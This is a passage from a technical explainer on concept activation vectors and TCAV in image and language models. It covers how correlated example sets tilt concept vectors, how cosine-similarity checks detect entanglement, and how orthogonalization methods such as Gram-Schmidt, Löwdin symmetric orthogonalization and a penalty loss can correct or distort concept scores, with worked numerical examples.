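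The design partly addresses this objection. The second version keeps green and blue striped triangles, which a network that relied on red alone would have missed. This network missed none, so it must recognise the shape without help from the colour. It also needs separate information about colour and shape to distinguish "blue triangles" from "green triangles" and "blue squares". Nicolson and colleagues argue that a class for every combination forces the network to represent the concepts separately before its final layer, and that an accurate network's use of each concept is therefore known.

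The first half of that argument is convincing, but the second isn't, because a network with a sufficient shape signal may still give red some weight. Common training objectives reward confident as well as correct outputs, and red can increase confidence about a red triangle without reducing accuracy. So the design shows that red is unnecessary, which makes heavy reliance on it less plausible but doesn't rule out some reliance.

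Recolouring the shapes would settle most of this. Suppose we take a picture with one striped red triangle, paint only the triangle blue, and compare the network's outputs for "striped triangles" on the two pictures. The training data included both kinds of picture. If the output stays the same over many such pairs, the network doesn't rely on red when it recognises triangles, and the high score for "red" is false. If the output drops, the score reflects a real effect of red, though it doesn't measure how large that effect is.

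The comparison should use the output before the network converts it to a probability, because at a probability of 0.9999 red can hardly add anything visible. The generator takes 0.004 seconds per picture, so the 5,000 pairs for this test would take about 40 seconds.

Painting a striped square red would instead test whether red can substitute for the missing shape. The two rules in the table give opposite answers here. But the training data contained no red squares, so the result would show how the network handles an unfamiliar object, and red may not play the same role in ordinary pictures.

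A second experiment could help find the cause of the tilt. The analyst would keep the network from the second version but estimate its "red" vector from the first version's pictures, in which red objects have all four shapes. If the score for "red" fell to the level of random vectors, the original example set would be the likely cause. If the score stayed high, the network might represent red and triangles in overlapping directions, or it might really use red.

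I think Nicolson and colleagues are probably right that entanglement inflated the score for "red". The example set provides a clear mechanism, and colour was hardly necessary for recognising this class. But their evidence that the network is insensitive to red is weaker than they suggest.

### A false positive without correlated labels

A concept that the model doesn't use can also score high when it is uncorrelated in the data with the one that the model uses. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) trained a small network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones. The bars were red or green, independently of their orientation. The network classified every test picture correctly.

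In this experiment the researchers did recolour the objects. Switching a bar between red and green changed the output probability by an average of 0.0011, so the network hardly relied on colour. Linear classifiers still identified the colour perfectly from all three layers. The derivatives along the colour vector, which pointed from red to green, were positive in the first two layers and negative in the third. They were smaller than those for orientation, yet colour passed the significance test in two of the three layers.

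Goyal and colleagues introduced these pictures for a case in which colour and orientation are correlated. In that case, as *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) summarises it, colour scores high because of confounding. Confounding can't explain a high colour score when the two are independent, because the bracketed term in the formula for the mean-difference vector is then zero and the colour vector has no systematic tilt towards orientation.

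The remaining derivative is close to zero, and its sign depends on small effects. One is estimation error, since a limited sample of bars will contain slightly more vertical ones in one colour than in the other. Another is the tiny response to colour measured in the recolouring test. If the remaining derivative has the same sign for all pictures, the TCAV score is 0 or 1. Schrouff and colleagues found that the scores of irrelevant concepts typically jumped between these extremes when they re-estimated the vectors from resampled data. The correct value would have been about 0.5. They found similar behaviour with photographs of objects pasted onto unrelated scenes, where they had also balanced the labels.

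The jumps are a warning sign, but they don't always appear. In the middle layer, colour seems to have scored 1 in nearly every resample. A small but real response to colour could cause this, as could a chance imbalance in the original sample that carried over into the resamples.

The two errors differ more clearly in the size of the derivative. In the bar experiment, the derivative for colour, the unused concept, is small. In the zebra example, the derivative for "striped" is 0.51, about 60% of the 0.86 for the body. An analyst who looked at sizes as well as signs would have a good chance of spotting the false positive for colour, but would still give stripes a large share of the credit.

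Schrouff and colleagues propose integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) as a remedy. ICS averages the derivative along the straight path from a baseline, such as the activations for a black picture, to the activations for the actual picture. It multiplies this average by the distance between the two sets of activations along the concept vector. The average ICS over pictures replaces the count of signs. The same difference appeared for the bars, where colour scored near zero and orientation remained high.

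Applied to the zebra example with a baseline of (0, 0), a zebra at (1, 1) gets

ICS for "striped" = (1, 1) · (0.86, 0.51) × 0.51 = 0.71

The "body" vector gets 1.18, and a vector along the true stripe direction would get 0. Taking size into account therefore lowers the score for stripes relative to the body but does not come close to removing it. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that confounded concept vectors are as much a problem for their method as for the original.

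It is harder to tell which error has occurred on real photographs. For the class "basketball" in an image classifier, the same researchers obtained TCAV scores of 1 for the ball, jersey, floor and hoop, 0.85 for perceived gender and 0.91 for perceived race. The ICS values for gender and race were indistinguishable from those of vectors trained on shuffled labels. This result resembles the bar experiment more than the zebra example, and suggests that the high TCAV scores for gender and race reflect small derivatives with a consistent sign.

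A poorly estimated concept vector can also produce a small ICS value, even when the concept has a real influence on the output. In a simple case that Schrouff and colleagues work out, ICS shrinks with the square of the cosine between the concept vector and the direction to which the output responds. The classifier behind the race vector was only 75% accurate, compared with about 99% for the ball and the other game concepts. The researchers warn that their result doesn't prove that the network is unbiased.

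## Detecting entanglement with cosine similarity and cross-concept tests

An analyst can't tell from a TCAV score for "striped" whether horses contributed to it, and so has to check the vector separately. The easiest check is to estimate vectors for several concepts at the same layer and compare their directions. A more direct check is to score pictures of horses with the "striped" vector.

### Building the matrix

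Nicolson and colleagues obtained their cosines for "red" and "triangle" in these steps:

1. For each concept, collect one set of pictures that show it.
2. Draw many negative sets of random pictures. They usually draw 30.
3. Train one vector for each combination of concept and negative set, so that every concept has 30 vectors.
4. For concepts A and B, average the cosine over all pairs of vectors with different negative sets:

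similarity(A, B) = Σ(r≠s) cos(v_A,r , v_B,s) / [R(R − 1)]

Here r and s number the negative sets and R is how many there are. With 30 sets, the average covers 870 pairs.

5. Enter the averages in a matrix with a row and a column for each concept. The diagonal holds each concept's similarity with itself.

Step 4 leaves out pairs of vectors with the same negative set because sharing a set can make the vectors more similar even if the concepts are unrelated. For example, if the set happens to contain many beaches, both vectors point away from beaches. To keep the sets separate, Wenkmann and Garreau divide one pool of random examples into subsets that don't overlap.

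For mean-difference vectors, a short calculation gives the size of this effect. Write

v_A = d_A + p_A − n_A

where d_A is the vector that unlimited pictures would give, p_A is the chance error in the average of the pictures with the concept, and n_A is the error in the average of those without it. In the dot product of v_A and v_B, independent errors average out to zero. But if both vectors use the same negative pictures, n_A and n_B are the same vector n, and the dot product gains ‖n‖², which is always positive.

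Now place the two-concept example in a layer with 512 dimensions and noise variance 0.25 in each. Estimate every vector from 50 pictures with the concept and 50 without. The error in an average of 50 pictures then has a squared length of about 512 × 0.25 / 50 = 2.56. The "striped" vector (1, 0.6) has a squared length of only 1.36, so its estimate has one of about 1.36 + 2 × 2.56 = 6.48. The expected cosines are:

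| Pair of vectors | Pictures in common | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| "Striped" and "horse-shaped body" | None | 0.19 |
| Two estimates of "striped" | None | 0.21 |
| Two estimates of "striped" | The striped pictures | 0.60 |
| Two perpendicular vectors of the same length | The negative pictures | 0.40 |

The vectors in the last row are unrelated, yet they appear twice as similar as the vectors for "striped" and "horse-shaped body", whose true cosine is 0.88.

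### What to compare a cosine with

A cosine of 0.19 looks harmless until one compares it with the 0.21 that two independent estimates of "striped" reach. If r_A and r_B are the cosines between independent estimates of the same concept, then

expected cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r_A × r_B)

In the example this gives 0.88 × 0.21 = 0.19. A concept's similarity with itself therefore limits how similar it can be to another concept, and the two concepts here are close to that limit.

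The diagonal of Nicolson and colleagues' matrix overstates this ceiling because all 30 vectors for a concept use the same concept pictures. In the example, the diagonal would be 0.60, so 0.19 would look like a modest overlap. Splitting the concept pictures as well as the negative ones avoids this, although each vector is then trained on fewer pictures.

Good classification doesn't guarantee a stable direction. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) computed mean-difference vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, from stories written by a language model. With 8 stories on each side, the typical vector ranked an unseen story from the correct side above one from the opposite side in 81 to 93% of comparisons, depending on the model. Yet two vectors for the same pair, computed from separate sets of 8 stories, had a cosine of 0.39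 to 0.47. The cosine was 0.91 to 0.93 with 128 stories, and 0.99 between vectors computed from two halves of the full 1,000.

The chance level is the cosine expected between unrelated vectors. *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (2024) proves that the cosine between independent random vectors approaches zero as the number of dimensions grows. In m dimensions its typical size is about 1/√m, which is 0.04 when m is 512. This estimate assumes that activations vary equally in all directions, but they usually vary far more in some than in others. If the variances along the principal directions are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the effective number of dimensions is (Σλ)² / Σλ². A layer with 2,048 neurons but only 50 effective dimensions has a chance level of 0.14 instead of 0.02.

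Vectors that represent no concept give a safer estimate of the chance level. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), a study of mathematical concepts in language models, used 20 "pseudo-concepts", each built from 90 randomly chosen texts. The cosine between a concept's vectors at adjacent layers was 0.88 to 0.90 for both real concepts and pseudo-concepts, so a cosine this high is not evidence that the model carries a concept from layer to layer.

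The correlation between the labels indicates how much similarity the example set alone could produce. For the two-concept example, the earlier formula 2r/(1 + r²) predicts a cosine of 0.88. If the measured cosine, corrected for noise, is close to that value, the example set alone could explain it. A much higher cosine suggests that the model's own directions overlap. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) shows the matrices of label correlations and cosine similarities side by side for portraits labeled for every concept. An analyst with separate picture sets for "striped" and "horse" doesn't have such labels and must first count the horses among the striped pictures.

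### Reducing the matrix to one number

With 20 concepts the matrix contains 190 different pairs. Erogullari and colleagues summarise it by the orthogonality of each concept:

O_A = 1 − (mean of |cos(v_A, v_B)| over all other concepts B)

A value of 1 means the vector is perpendicular to all the others, and 0 means they all lie on the same line. The average over concepts describes the whole set. *SCoCCA* (2026) uses the same kind of measure, averaged over all pairs, for concepts in an image-text model.

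Root-mean-square overlap is the square root of the mean squared cosine. Squaring gives large cosines more weight, which can reverse a ranking:

| Cosines with the 19 other concepts | Orthogonality | Root-mean-square overlap |
|---|---|---|
| One of 0.9, the rest 0 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| All 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The concept in the top row looks less entangled by orthogonality, although its vector is almost identical to another one. Both measures can hide a single bad pair in a large set, and both ignore the sign of the cosine, so it makes sense to report the largest cosines as well.

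The squared cosine is also the fraction of A's squared length that is lost when B's direction is removed from A's vector. At a cosine of 0.6, the vector loses 36% of its squared length, and its length falls to 80%. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) extends this result to concepts that occupy several directions each, but notes that the effect on meaning needs a separate evaluation. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) applies the measure to language models, using ten directions per concept. It reports a mean squared cosine of about 0.34 between sentiment and depression (a root-mean-square overlap of 0.58), and about 0.2 between political stance and either of the other two (a root-mean-square overlap of 0.45).

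### Scoring one concept's pictures with another's vector

To test whether the "striped" vector responds to horse-shaped bodies, one can compute its dot product with the activations for new pictures of horses and compare the results with those for random images. This test doesn't require estimating a vector for the body. Nicolson and colleagues did this with the "red" and "triangle" vectors.

Comparing scores across examples can reveal what the angles between vectors miss. In the two-concept example, the pure vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but without noise their scores on the example set correlate at 0.6 because the concepts themselves are correlated. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) warns that, conversely, two models can use similar directions and still produce different activations across samples, for instance because they apply different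 thresholds.

The test still has to hold stripes fixed, and a comparison with random images doesn't. Suppose the random images show almost no stripes or horses, and 80% of the horse pictures are zebras. The average differences in score are then:

| Comparison | Tilted vector (1, 0.6) | Pure vector (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Horse pictures minus random images | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Zebras minus striped shirts | 0.6 | 0 |
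| Brown horses minus teapots | 0.6 | 0 |

The comparison with random images flags both vectors, while the lower two rows clear the pure vector and measure the tilt of the other.

Nicolson and colleagues' formal definition requires complete separation, so the tilted vector would not count as entangled under it either. That vector gives a brown horse 0.6 and a striped shirt 1, so the scores of pictures with and without a body overlap even without noise. If all four combinations of stripes and bodies occur, a "striped" vector meets the definition only when it responds more strongly to bodies than to stripes. A much smaller response to bodies was enough to give an unused concept a TCAV score of 1.

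A graded measure is more useful because an analyst does not have to decide at what point a vector counts as entangled. The analyst can instead report the percentage of random pairs in which the vector ranks a zebra above a striped shirt, with a margin of error. With a noise variance of 0.25, the tilted vector does so in 77% of pairs. A vector that ignores bodies would do so in 50%, and the definition requires 100%.

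### Hedges and skin lesions

Nicolson and colleagues computed the matrix for a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet. The concepts most similar to "field" were "grass" and "earth", and those most similar to "sidewalk" were "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". A hedge looks nothing like a sidewalk, but the researchers found that many of the hedges in the example set stood next to a path or road.

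The matrix is probably most useful for showing which of many example sets need a closer look. The explanation is less clear for "field" and "grass". Most fields are grassy, so a high cosine could come from any of the example set, the training data or the meaning of the words. We therefore can't infer much about the source of a similarity from the fact that it makes intuitive sense.

Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma in pictures of skin lesions and estimated vectors for clinical features from 70 pictures per concept. Experts had labelled each feature as regular, irregular or absent. The linear classifiers were only 50 to 65% accurate when the negative set was random lesions, and 60 to 75% accurate when it was lesions without the feature. But the regular and irregular forms of a feature then shared a negative set, and the vectors for opposites such as regular and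 irregular blood-vessel patterns were often the most similar pairs.

The earlier calculation explained this for perpendicular directions. For the general case, measure all averages from the average random lesion. Let a be the average for "regular", b for "irregular" and n for "absent". The mean-difference vectors are a − n and b − n, and their dot product is

(a − n) · (b − n) = a·b − a·n − b·n + ‖n‖²

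With random lesions as the negative set, n is close to zero and only a·b remains. With "absent" lesions, ‖n‖² adds similarity whatever a and b are. This term doesn't shrink with more pictures, because it reflects a real difference between lesions without vessel patterns and lesions in general. In the earlier example, switching from random to "absent" lesions moves the cosine from −0.5 to +0.5 in the same model, because both vectors now largely represent "has a vessel pattern".

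The high similarity disappeared when Nicolson and colleagues went back to random lesions. They saw this as support for their explanation, but the support is weak because vectors from classifiers that barely beat guessing consist mostly of noise, which pulls every cosine towards zero. A better test would give two unrelated concepts the same set of "absent" lesions and see whether their similarity rises.

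The TCAV scores showed no sign of a problem. Irregular features scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many of the scores agreed across layers. Nicolson and colleagues still rejected the scores from both negative sets, one set because its classifiers were poor and the other because of the matrix. Regular lesions would make a better negative set for "irregular" when testing whether irregularity matters, as in Kim and colleagues' relative CAVs.

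### What a cosine leaves open

The cosine similarity matrix depends only on the activations at one layer. Replacing everything after that layer could change the outputs completely without changing any of the cosines. A high cosine between "striped" and "horse-shaped body" therefore cannot show whether the model uses both concepts, one or neither.

Cosine similarity also cannot show whether the overlap comes from the example set or the model, so the analyst has to re-estimate the vectors from a balanced set. For an artifact that tends to occur with one class, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends taking all the examples from the same class, so that differences between classes cannot enter the vector. The size and even the sign of any remaining overlap still depend on the type of vector.

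Suppose stripes move the activations along (1, 0) and bodies along (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6. With a balanced example set, the mean-difference vectors are exactly these two. A noise-free classifier for stripes needs weights that give 1 for the stripe direction and 0 for the body direction:

| | Stripes | Body | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vectors | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 |
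| Classifier vectors | (1, −0.75) | (0, 1.25) | −0.6 |

The cosine changes sign even though the model and pictures are the same. The classifier for stripes has to subtract the part of the body direction that looks like stripes, which turns its vector away from the body direction. The projection test is clearer, because adding a body raises the score of the mean-difference vector for stripes by 0.6 but doesn't change the classifier vector's score, despite its cosine of −0.6. Cosines from different kinds of vector are therefore not comparable.

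Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, trace this to a difference in what the vectors describe. A mean difference is a displacement of the activations, whereas classifier weights are a rule for computing a score from them. If a neuron's activations become ten times larger, the corresponding coordinate of the mean difference also becomes ten times larger, but the classifier needs a weight only a tenth as large to produce the same score. Neither a displacement nor a scoring rule requires a notion of angle, which the analyst adds by computing a cosine.

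That choice matters because networks with identical outputs can have different angles. In a network with ReLU units, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output unchanged. If the neuron is the second coordinate in the example, the mean-difference vectors become (1, 0) and (0.6, 8), and their cosine falls from 0.6 to 0.07. Dividing the neuron's activations by 10 would raise the cosine to 0.99. The directional derivative along either vector stays the same in both cases, because the gradient in that coordinate scales by the inverse factor.

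Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, made the argument for language models. Such a model chooses the next word by taking dot products between a vector for the text so far and a vector for each possible word. Any invertible linear change to the word vectors, with a compensating change to the text vectors, leaves all predictions the same. The model's predictions therefore give no reason to prefer the ordinary dot product when one measures angles between word vectors. As a replacement, Park and colleagues proposed a "causal inner product", which makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently of each other. They estimate it as

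⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ y

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. This gives less weight to directions in which the word vectors vary a lot.

Critics doubt that perpendicular vectors under this measure reveal much about meaning. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, reported that the same pattern appears almost everywhere, even where it shouldn't. Yao and colleagues, summarising the objection, give one reason, which is that vectors in high-dimensional spaces tend to be nearly perpendicular anyway, and rescaling by the covariance can add to this. A cosine of zero under this measure is therefore evidence that the model treats two concepts as independent only if unrelated vectors give clearly different values.

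One can reply that the angles an analyst finds in a particular trained network are facts about that network. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they want to see the same angles in repeated training runs before anyone generalizes.

A high cosine may also reflect a real relationship. Roads and sidewalks do occur together, and a representation that made them unrelated would lose that information. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, therefore examine how well concept representations capture such relationships. Nicolson and colleagues describe their metrics as useful but note that they don't cover the effect on TCAV scores. A related approach compares whole matrices of pairwise similarities rather than single cosines. In the study of mathematical concepts, each vector's direction changed from layer to layer, but the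 similarity matrices at two layers agreed almost perfectly, at 0.98 to 0.99. The pattern of relationships is therefore reproducible, but a bias in the example set would be too if the same examples produced the vectors at both layers.

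## Making concept vectors perpendicular

In the two-concept example, the estimated vectors for "striped" and "horse-shaped body" have a cosine of 0.88, although the model's own directions are perpendicular. One possible remedy is orthogonalization, which adjusts a set of vectors so that they are all perpendicular to each other. Several methods do this, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

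### Subtracting a projection

The simplest method removes from one vector the part that lies along another. With v1 = (1, 0.6) for stripes and v2 = (0.6, 1) for the body, this gives

v1 − [(v1 · v2) / ‖v2‖²]·v2 = (1, 0.6) − 0.88·(0.6, 1) = (0.47, −0.28)

Scaled to length 1, the new stripes vector is (0.86, −0.51). For the earlier model, whose output depends only on the body and has gradient (0, 1), the derivative for stripes changes from 0.51 to −0.51, so the TCAV score drops from 1 to 0. An analyst would wrongly conclude from the old score that stripes favour "zebra", and from the new score that they count against it.

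The subtraction overshoots because the body vector is tilted towards stripes. Subtracting the projection on the true body direction, (0, 1), would have given (1, 0). Subtracting a projection therefore fixes one vector only if the other is already correct.

*Probing the Probes* applies a projection in more favourable conditions. For the concept "car", it removes the vector of its second classifier from the ordinary "car" vector. That classifier was trained without any pictures of cars, so the subtraction probably took away less of the car itself. The researchers then generated images that strongly activate each vector. The images for the ordinary vector showed vegetation and pieces of road, which were much fainter in those for the corrected one, but this is one example, judged by eye.

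For more than two concepts, the Gram-Schmidt procedure repeats the projection. It keeps the first vector, makes the second perpendicular to it, makes the third perpendicular to both, and so on. The result depends on where the analyst starts:

| Method | "Striped" vector | "Body" vector | Derivative for stripes | TCAV score for stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.86, 0.51) | (0.51, 0.86) | 0.51 | 1 |
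| Gram-Schmidt, stripes first | (0.86, 0.51) | (−0.51, 0.86) | 0.51 | 1 |
| Gram-Schmidt, body first | (0.86, −0.51) | (0.51, 0.86) | −0.51 | 0 |
| True directions | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | No consistent sign |

Starting the orthogonalization from stripes does not correct the stripes vector, so the false score of 1 remains. But the cosine between the two vectors is 0 in each of the last three rows, so a cosine of 0 after orthogonalization is not evidence that the vectors are right.

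### Symmetric orthogonalization

*Centrality of Lowdin orthogonalizations* (2011) contrasts sequential methods such as Gram-Schmidt with "democratic" ones, which handle all the vectors at once. The best-known democratic method is symmetric orthogonalization, which Löwdin introduced for electron orbitals in quantum chemistry. *LOCU* (2026) gives the formula. Put the vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix S, and let G = SᵀS be the matrix of their dot products. The new vectors are the columns of

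E = S·G^(−1/2)

In the two-concept example, the new stripes vector is 1.5625 times the old one minus 0.9375 times the old body vector:

1.5625·(1, 0.6) − 0.9375·(0.6, 1) = (1, 0)

The body vector becomes (0, 1) in the same way, so the method recovers both true directions.

*Symmetric orthogonalization and probabilistic weights in resource quantification* (2025) illustrates that, for two vectors of length 1, the method turns both outwards by the same angle until they are 90 degrees apart. The estimated vectors are 28 degrees apart, so each turns by 31 degrees, which is exactly how far the correlation had tilted it. More generally, *Orthogonal Over-Parameterized Training* (2020) describes the result as the perpendicular set closest to the original vectors, though this need not be the true set.

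Symmetric orthogonalization works in the example because both vectors lean equally far. They lean by different amounts in the earlier set of pictures, where half show a horse, a tenth show a saddle, and every saddle is on a horse. There, the "saddle" vector leans 29 degrees towards the horse direction, while the "horse" vector leans only 11 degrees towards the saddle direction. After scaling both to length 1, symmetric orthogonalization turns each by 20 degrees. This leaves the saddle vector leaning 9 degrees towards the horse direction and the horse vector leaning 9 degrees away from the saddle direction. For a model that uses only horses, the derivative for "saddle" falls from 0.49 to 0.15, but the TCAV score is still 1.

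Symmetric orthogonalization also can't remove a concept for which the analyst has no vector. The new vectors are combinations of the old ones, so whatever the old ones share can remain. Suppose striped animals and horses both tend to stand on grass. If the coordinates represent stripes, horses and grass, the two vectors might be (1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.6, 1, 0.3). The new stripes vector is then (0.98, −0.02, 0.18). Its horse coordinate is close to zero, but stripes would still score 1 for a model that used only grass.

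### When the true directions overlap

Now suppose that the example set is balanced, but the model represents stripes along (1, 0) and bodies along (0.6, 0.8). The mean-difference vectors equal these directions, so they need no correction. Symmetric orthogonalization still turns each by 18 degrees, to (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95).

Consider a model that uses only the body. Its gradient is (0, 1.25), because adding stripes must leave the output alone and adding a body must raise it by 1:

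(0, 1.25) · (1, 0) = 0

(0, 1.25) · (0.6, 0.8) = 1

Along the new stripes vector, the derivative is 1.25 × (−0.32) = −0.40. Stripes therefore appear to lower the output, with a TCAV score of 0, although repainting the coat would not change the output. The derivative along the original stripes vector was correct. The true directions here are not perpendicular, so any method that requires perpendicular vectors must get at least one of them wrong.

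A cosine alone, such as the 0.6 here, isn't enough to tell whether the overlap comes from the model or the example set. If the model's directions were perpendicular and the labels correlated at 1/3, the mean-difference vectors would also have a cosine of 0.6, and symmetric orthogonalization would recover those directions exactly. An analyst could tell the two cases apart by balancing the example set, but the mean-difference vectors would then be correct without orthogonalization. The method is therefore most useful when balanced examples are unavailable, which is also when it is hardest to check the assumption that the model's directions are perpendicular.

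A weaker condition than perpendicularity allows concept vectors to overlap. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) learns two vectors for each concept, a filter that detects the concept and a signal vector that describes how the concept changes the activations. The training penalises overlap between the filter of one concept and the signal vector of another. In the example, the filters (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) satisfy this condition, even though the signal vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6.

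This condition alone doesn't identify the true directions, because the tilted vectors (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1) also have a pair of filters that satisfy it. The method therefore also restricts the estimate of each signal vector to image patches where the filter detects the concept. This avoids the bias from co-occurrence if the concepts' strengths vary independently within those patches.

### Are concepts perpendicular inside networks?

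There is a theoretical argument that concept vectors should be perpendicular, at least in networks that handle new combinations of concepts well. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) asked what activations must look like for linear classifiers to learn concepts from some combinations and recognise them in all the others. For example, a stripe detector trained without striped shirts should still work on them. They also required the predicted probabilities to stay the same when the classifiers are retrained on a different permitted set of combinations.

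Uselis and colleagues proved that, for concepts that are either present or absent and under standard training, each activation must be a sum of one vector per concept, and the changes that different concepts make must be perpendicular. They call the requirement that probabilities stay unchanged an idealisation. A network that meets it only roughly may have directions that are only roughly perpendicular.

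Their measurements fit this. They examined widely used image networks on image collections in which attributes such as shape, colour and position vary systematically. The average similarity between the directions of different attributes was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Sums of one vector per attribute explained only about 40 to 60% of the variation they measured.

Even an overlap of 0.1 can change a TCAV score, because TCAV counts only the signs of derivatives. If the true directions have a cosine of 0.1, symmetric orthogonalization turns each by about 3 degrees. For a model that uses only the body, the derivative for stripes then goes from 0 to −0.05, and its TCAV score becomes 0. An analyst could see that the effect is small by checking the size of the derivative, which is only a twentieth of that for the body.

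The theorem also doesn't cover different values of one attribute, such as red and blue. Shape and position are about as independent as attributes can be, so the low average may not carry over to correlated attributes such as beards and moustaches. In the word-list networks of Prieto and colleagues, no two months of the year had perpendicular directions, yet a linear readout recovered the months, explaining 98% of their variance. Overlap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network fails to distinguish two concepts.

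The amount of overlap also differed between groups of words in the same network. As the compressed layer grew, the months became nearly perpendicular, while the Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern, so a single rule for all pairs would have been wrong for at least one group. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly objects that some features share dimensions because of real structure in the data, and that treating them as independent directions loses information about that structure.

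Some evidence does support treating concept directions as perpendicular, including the toy experiments mentioned earlier, in which correlated features became perpendicular. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) cites similar results by Elhage and colleagues. Its method for language models splits a concept into a direction shared by all settings and a perpendicular part specific to each setting, which it describes as an idealisation. In a test where the true parts were not perpendicular, the method's accuracy stayed above 99%, compared with 95.8% for the best single direction. A false assumption can therefore still help prediction, but a concept score also depends on the direction itself being right.

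*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) stresses that whether two vectors are perpendicular depends on how one measures angles. In the case where symmetric orthogonalization worked, suppose we rescale the second neuron by a factor of 10, as in the earlier example. The mean-difference vectors become (1, 6) and (0.6, 10). After scaling to length 1, symmetric orthogonalization turns them into (0.78, 0.62) and (−0.62, 0.78). The gradient of the body-only model is now (0, 0.1), so the derivatives are 0.062 for stripes and 0.078 for the body. Because the derivative for stripes is positive, stripes again get a false score of 1, even though the network computes exactly the same function as before.

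### A penalty instead of a rule

Erogullari and colleagues let the analyst choose how strongly to enforce perpendicularity. They estimate all the vectors together by minimising

L = L_fit + α·L_orth

L_fit measures how badly the vectors predict the activations from the concept labels. On its own, it gives the mean-difference vectors. The other term penalises overlap:

L_orth = ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

The rows of C are the concept vectors, scaled to length 1, so CCᵀ is their cosine similarity matrix. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The double bars stand for the sum of all squared entries. For the two vectors in the running example, this sum is 2 × 0.88² ≈ 1.55. It would be 0 if they were perpendicular.

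The number α sets the strength of the penalty on vectors that aren't perpendicular. At α = 0, the vectors keep their original angles. Analysts can also give chosen pairs an extra weight β, so that the penalty mainly separates concepts known to be entangled. Because β is squared in the penalty, a β of 100 multiplies the penalty for that pair by 10,000.

In the two-concept example, the best-fitting perpendicular pair is (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same as for symmetric orthogonalization. The results also match when the true directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), where both methods give (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95). A strong penalty therefore corrects the vectors in the first case but gives the wrong directions in the second, as symmetric orthogonalization does. A weaker penalty makes a smaller correction, but the loss does not measure how much of the overlap came from the example set.

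Erogullari and colleagues tested the loss on two collections of pictures:

- CelebA has portraits labeled for 40 attributes. The networks had learned to recognise blond hair.
- FunnyBirds has computer-generated birds. The researchers gave 70% of the birds with a given beak the same type of tail.

They trained two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet18, on each collection. Starting from mean-difference vectors at the last convolutional layer, they minimised the new loss for 300 passes over the data. The vectors became perpendicular or nearly so in every case. Because the loss rewards perpendicular vectors, this result shows that the optimisation works and that the layer has enough dimensions for the vectors, but not whether the new directions represent their concepts better.

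### Does detection survive?

As a check, the researchers tracked AUROC, the proportion of pairs in which a picture with the concept scores higher on the vector than one without it. The average usually rose at first, then fell and settled slightly below its starting value. In the VGG16 network for CelebA, AUROC rose most for "Pale Skin", fell most for "Young", and barely changed for "Black Hair", though all three vectors became more perpendicular to the rest.

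A small loss is compatible with a successful repair. CelebA's attributes are correlated, and a tilted vector can exploit this. In the two-concept example with noise variance 0.25, the AUROC for stripes would be:

| "Striped" vector | Test pictures correlated at 0.6 | Balanced test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Tilted, (1, 0.6) | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| True, (1, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Overcorrected, (0.86, −0.51) | 0.76 | 0.86 |

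On correlated pictures, the true vector does slightly worse than the tilted one. The drop for "Young" could therefore mean that its vector got cleaner or that it got worse, and a balanced test set could help distinguish the two. Severe overcorrection would have caused a much larger drop, so the stable average is evidence that most vectors were not severely overcorrected.

AUROC is less informative about milder errors. In the example with true directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), a balanced set and the same noise, orthogonalization raises the AUROC for stripes from 0.89 to 0.90, even though the resulting vector is the one that made stripes appear to lower the output. It detects stripes better because it subtracts some of the body's contribution to the score, but it no longer matches how stripes change the activations. Erogullari and colleagues think AUROC rose early on because estimating the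 vectors together makes better use of the space. Some of the gain could have come from this kind of subtraction instead.

The researchers varied the penalty's weight, α, from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ on VGG16, starting from random vectors. Small values raised AUROC slightly. Between 10⁻⁴ and 1, the vectors could be fully perpendicular and still detect their concepts well, but AUROC collapsed at much larger values. Since the vectors were already perpendicular at smaller values, a heavier penalty could not improve them further. It probably outweighed the fit term during optimisation, leaving vectors that were perpendicular but close to arbitrary.

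### Inserting a necktie and removing a timestamp

Better evidence comes from effects that the loss doesn't reward. Erogullari and colleagues tested for such effects with an image generator trained on CelebA. They encoded a portrait, moved the code along the "necktie" vector and decoded the result into an image. The ordinary vector added a tie, but also eyeglasses and the facial hair mentioned earlier. The orthogonalized vector added the tie with much less change to the face.

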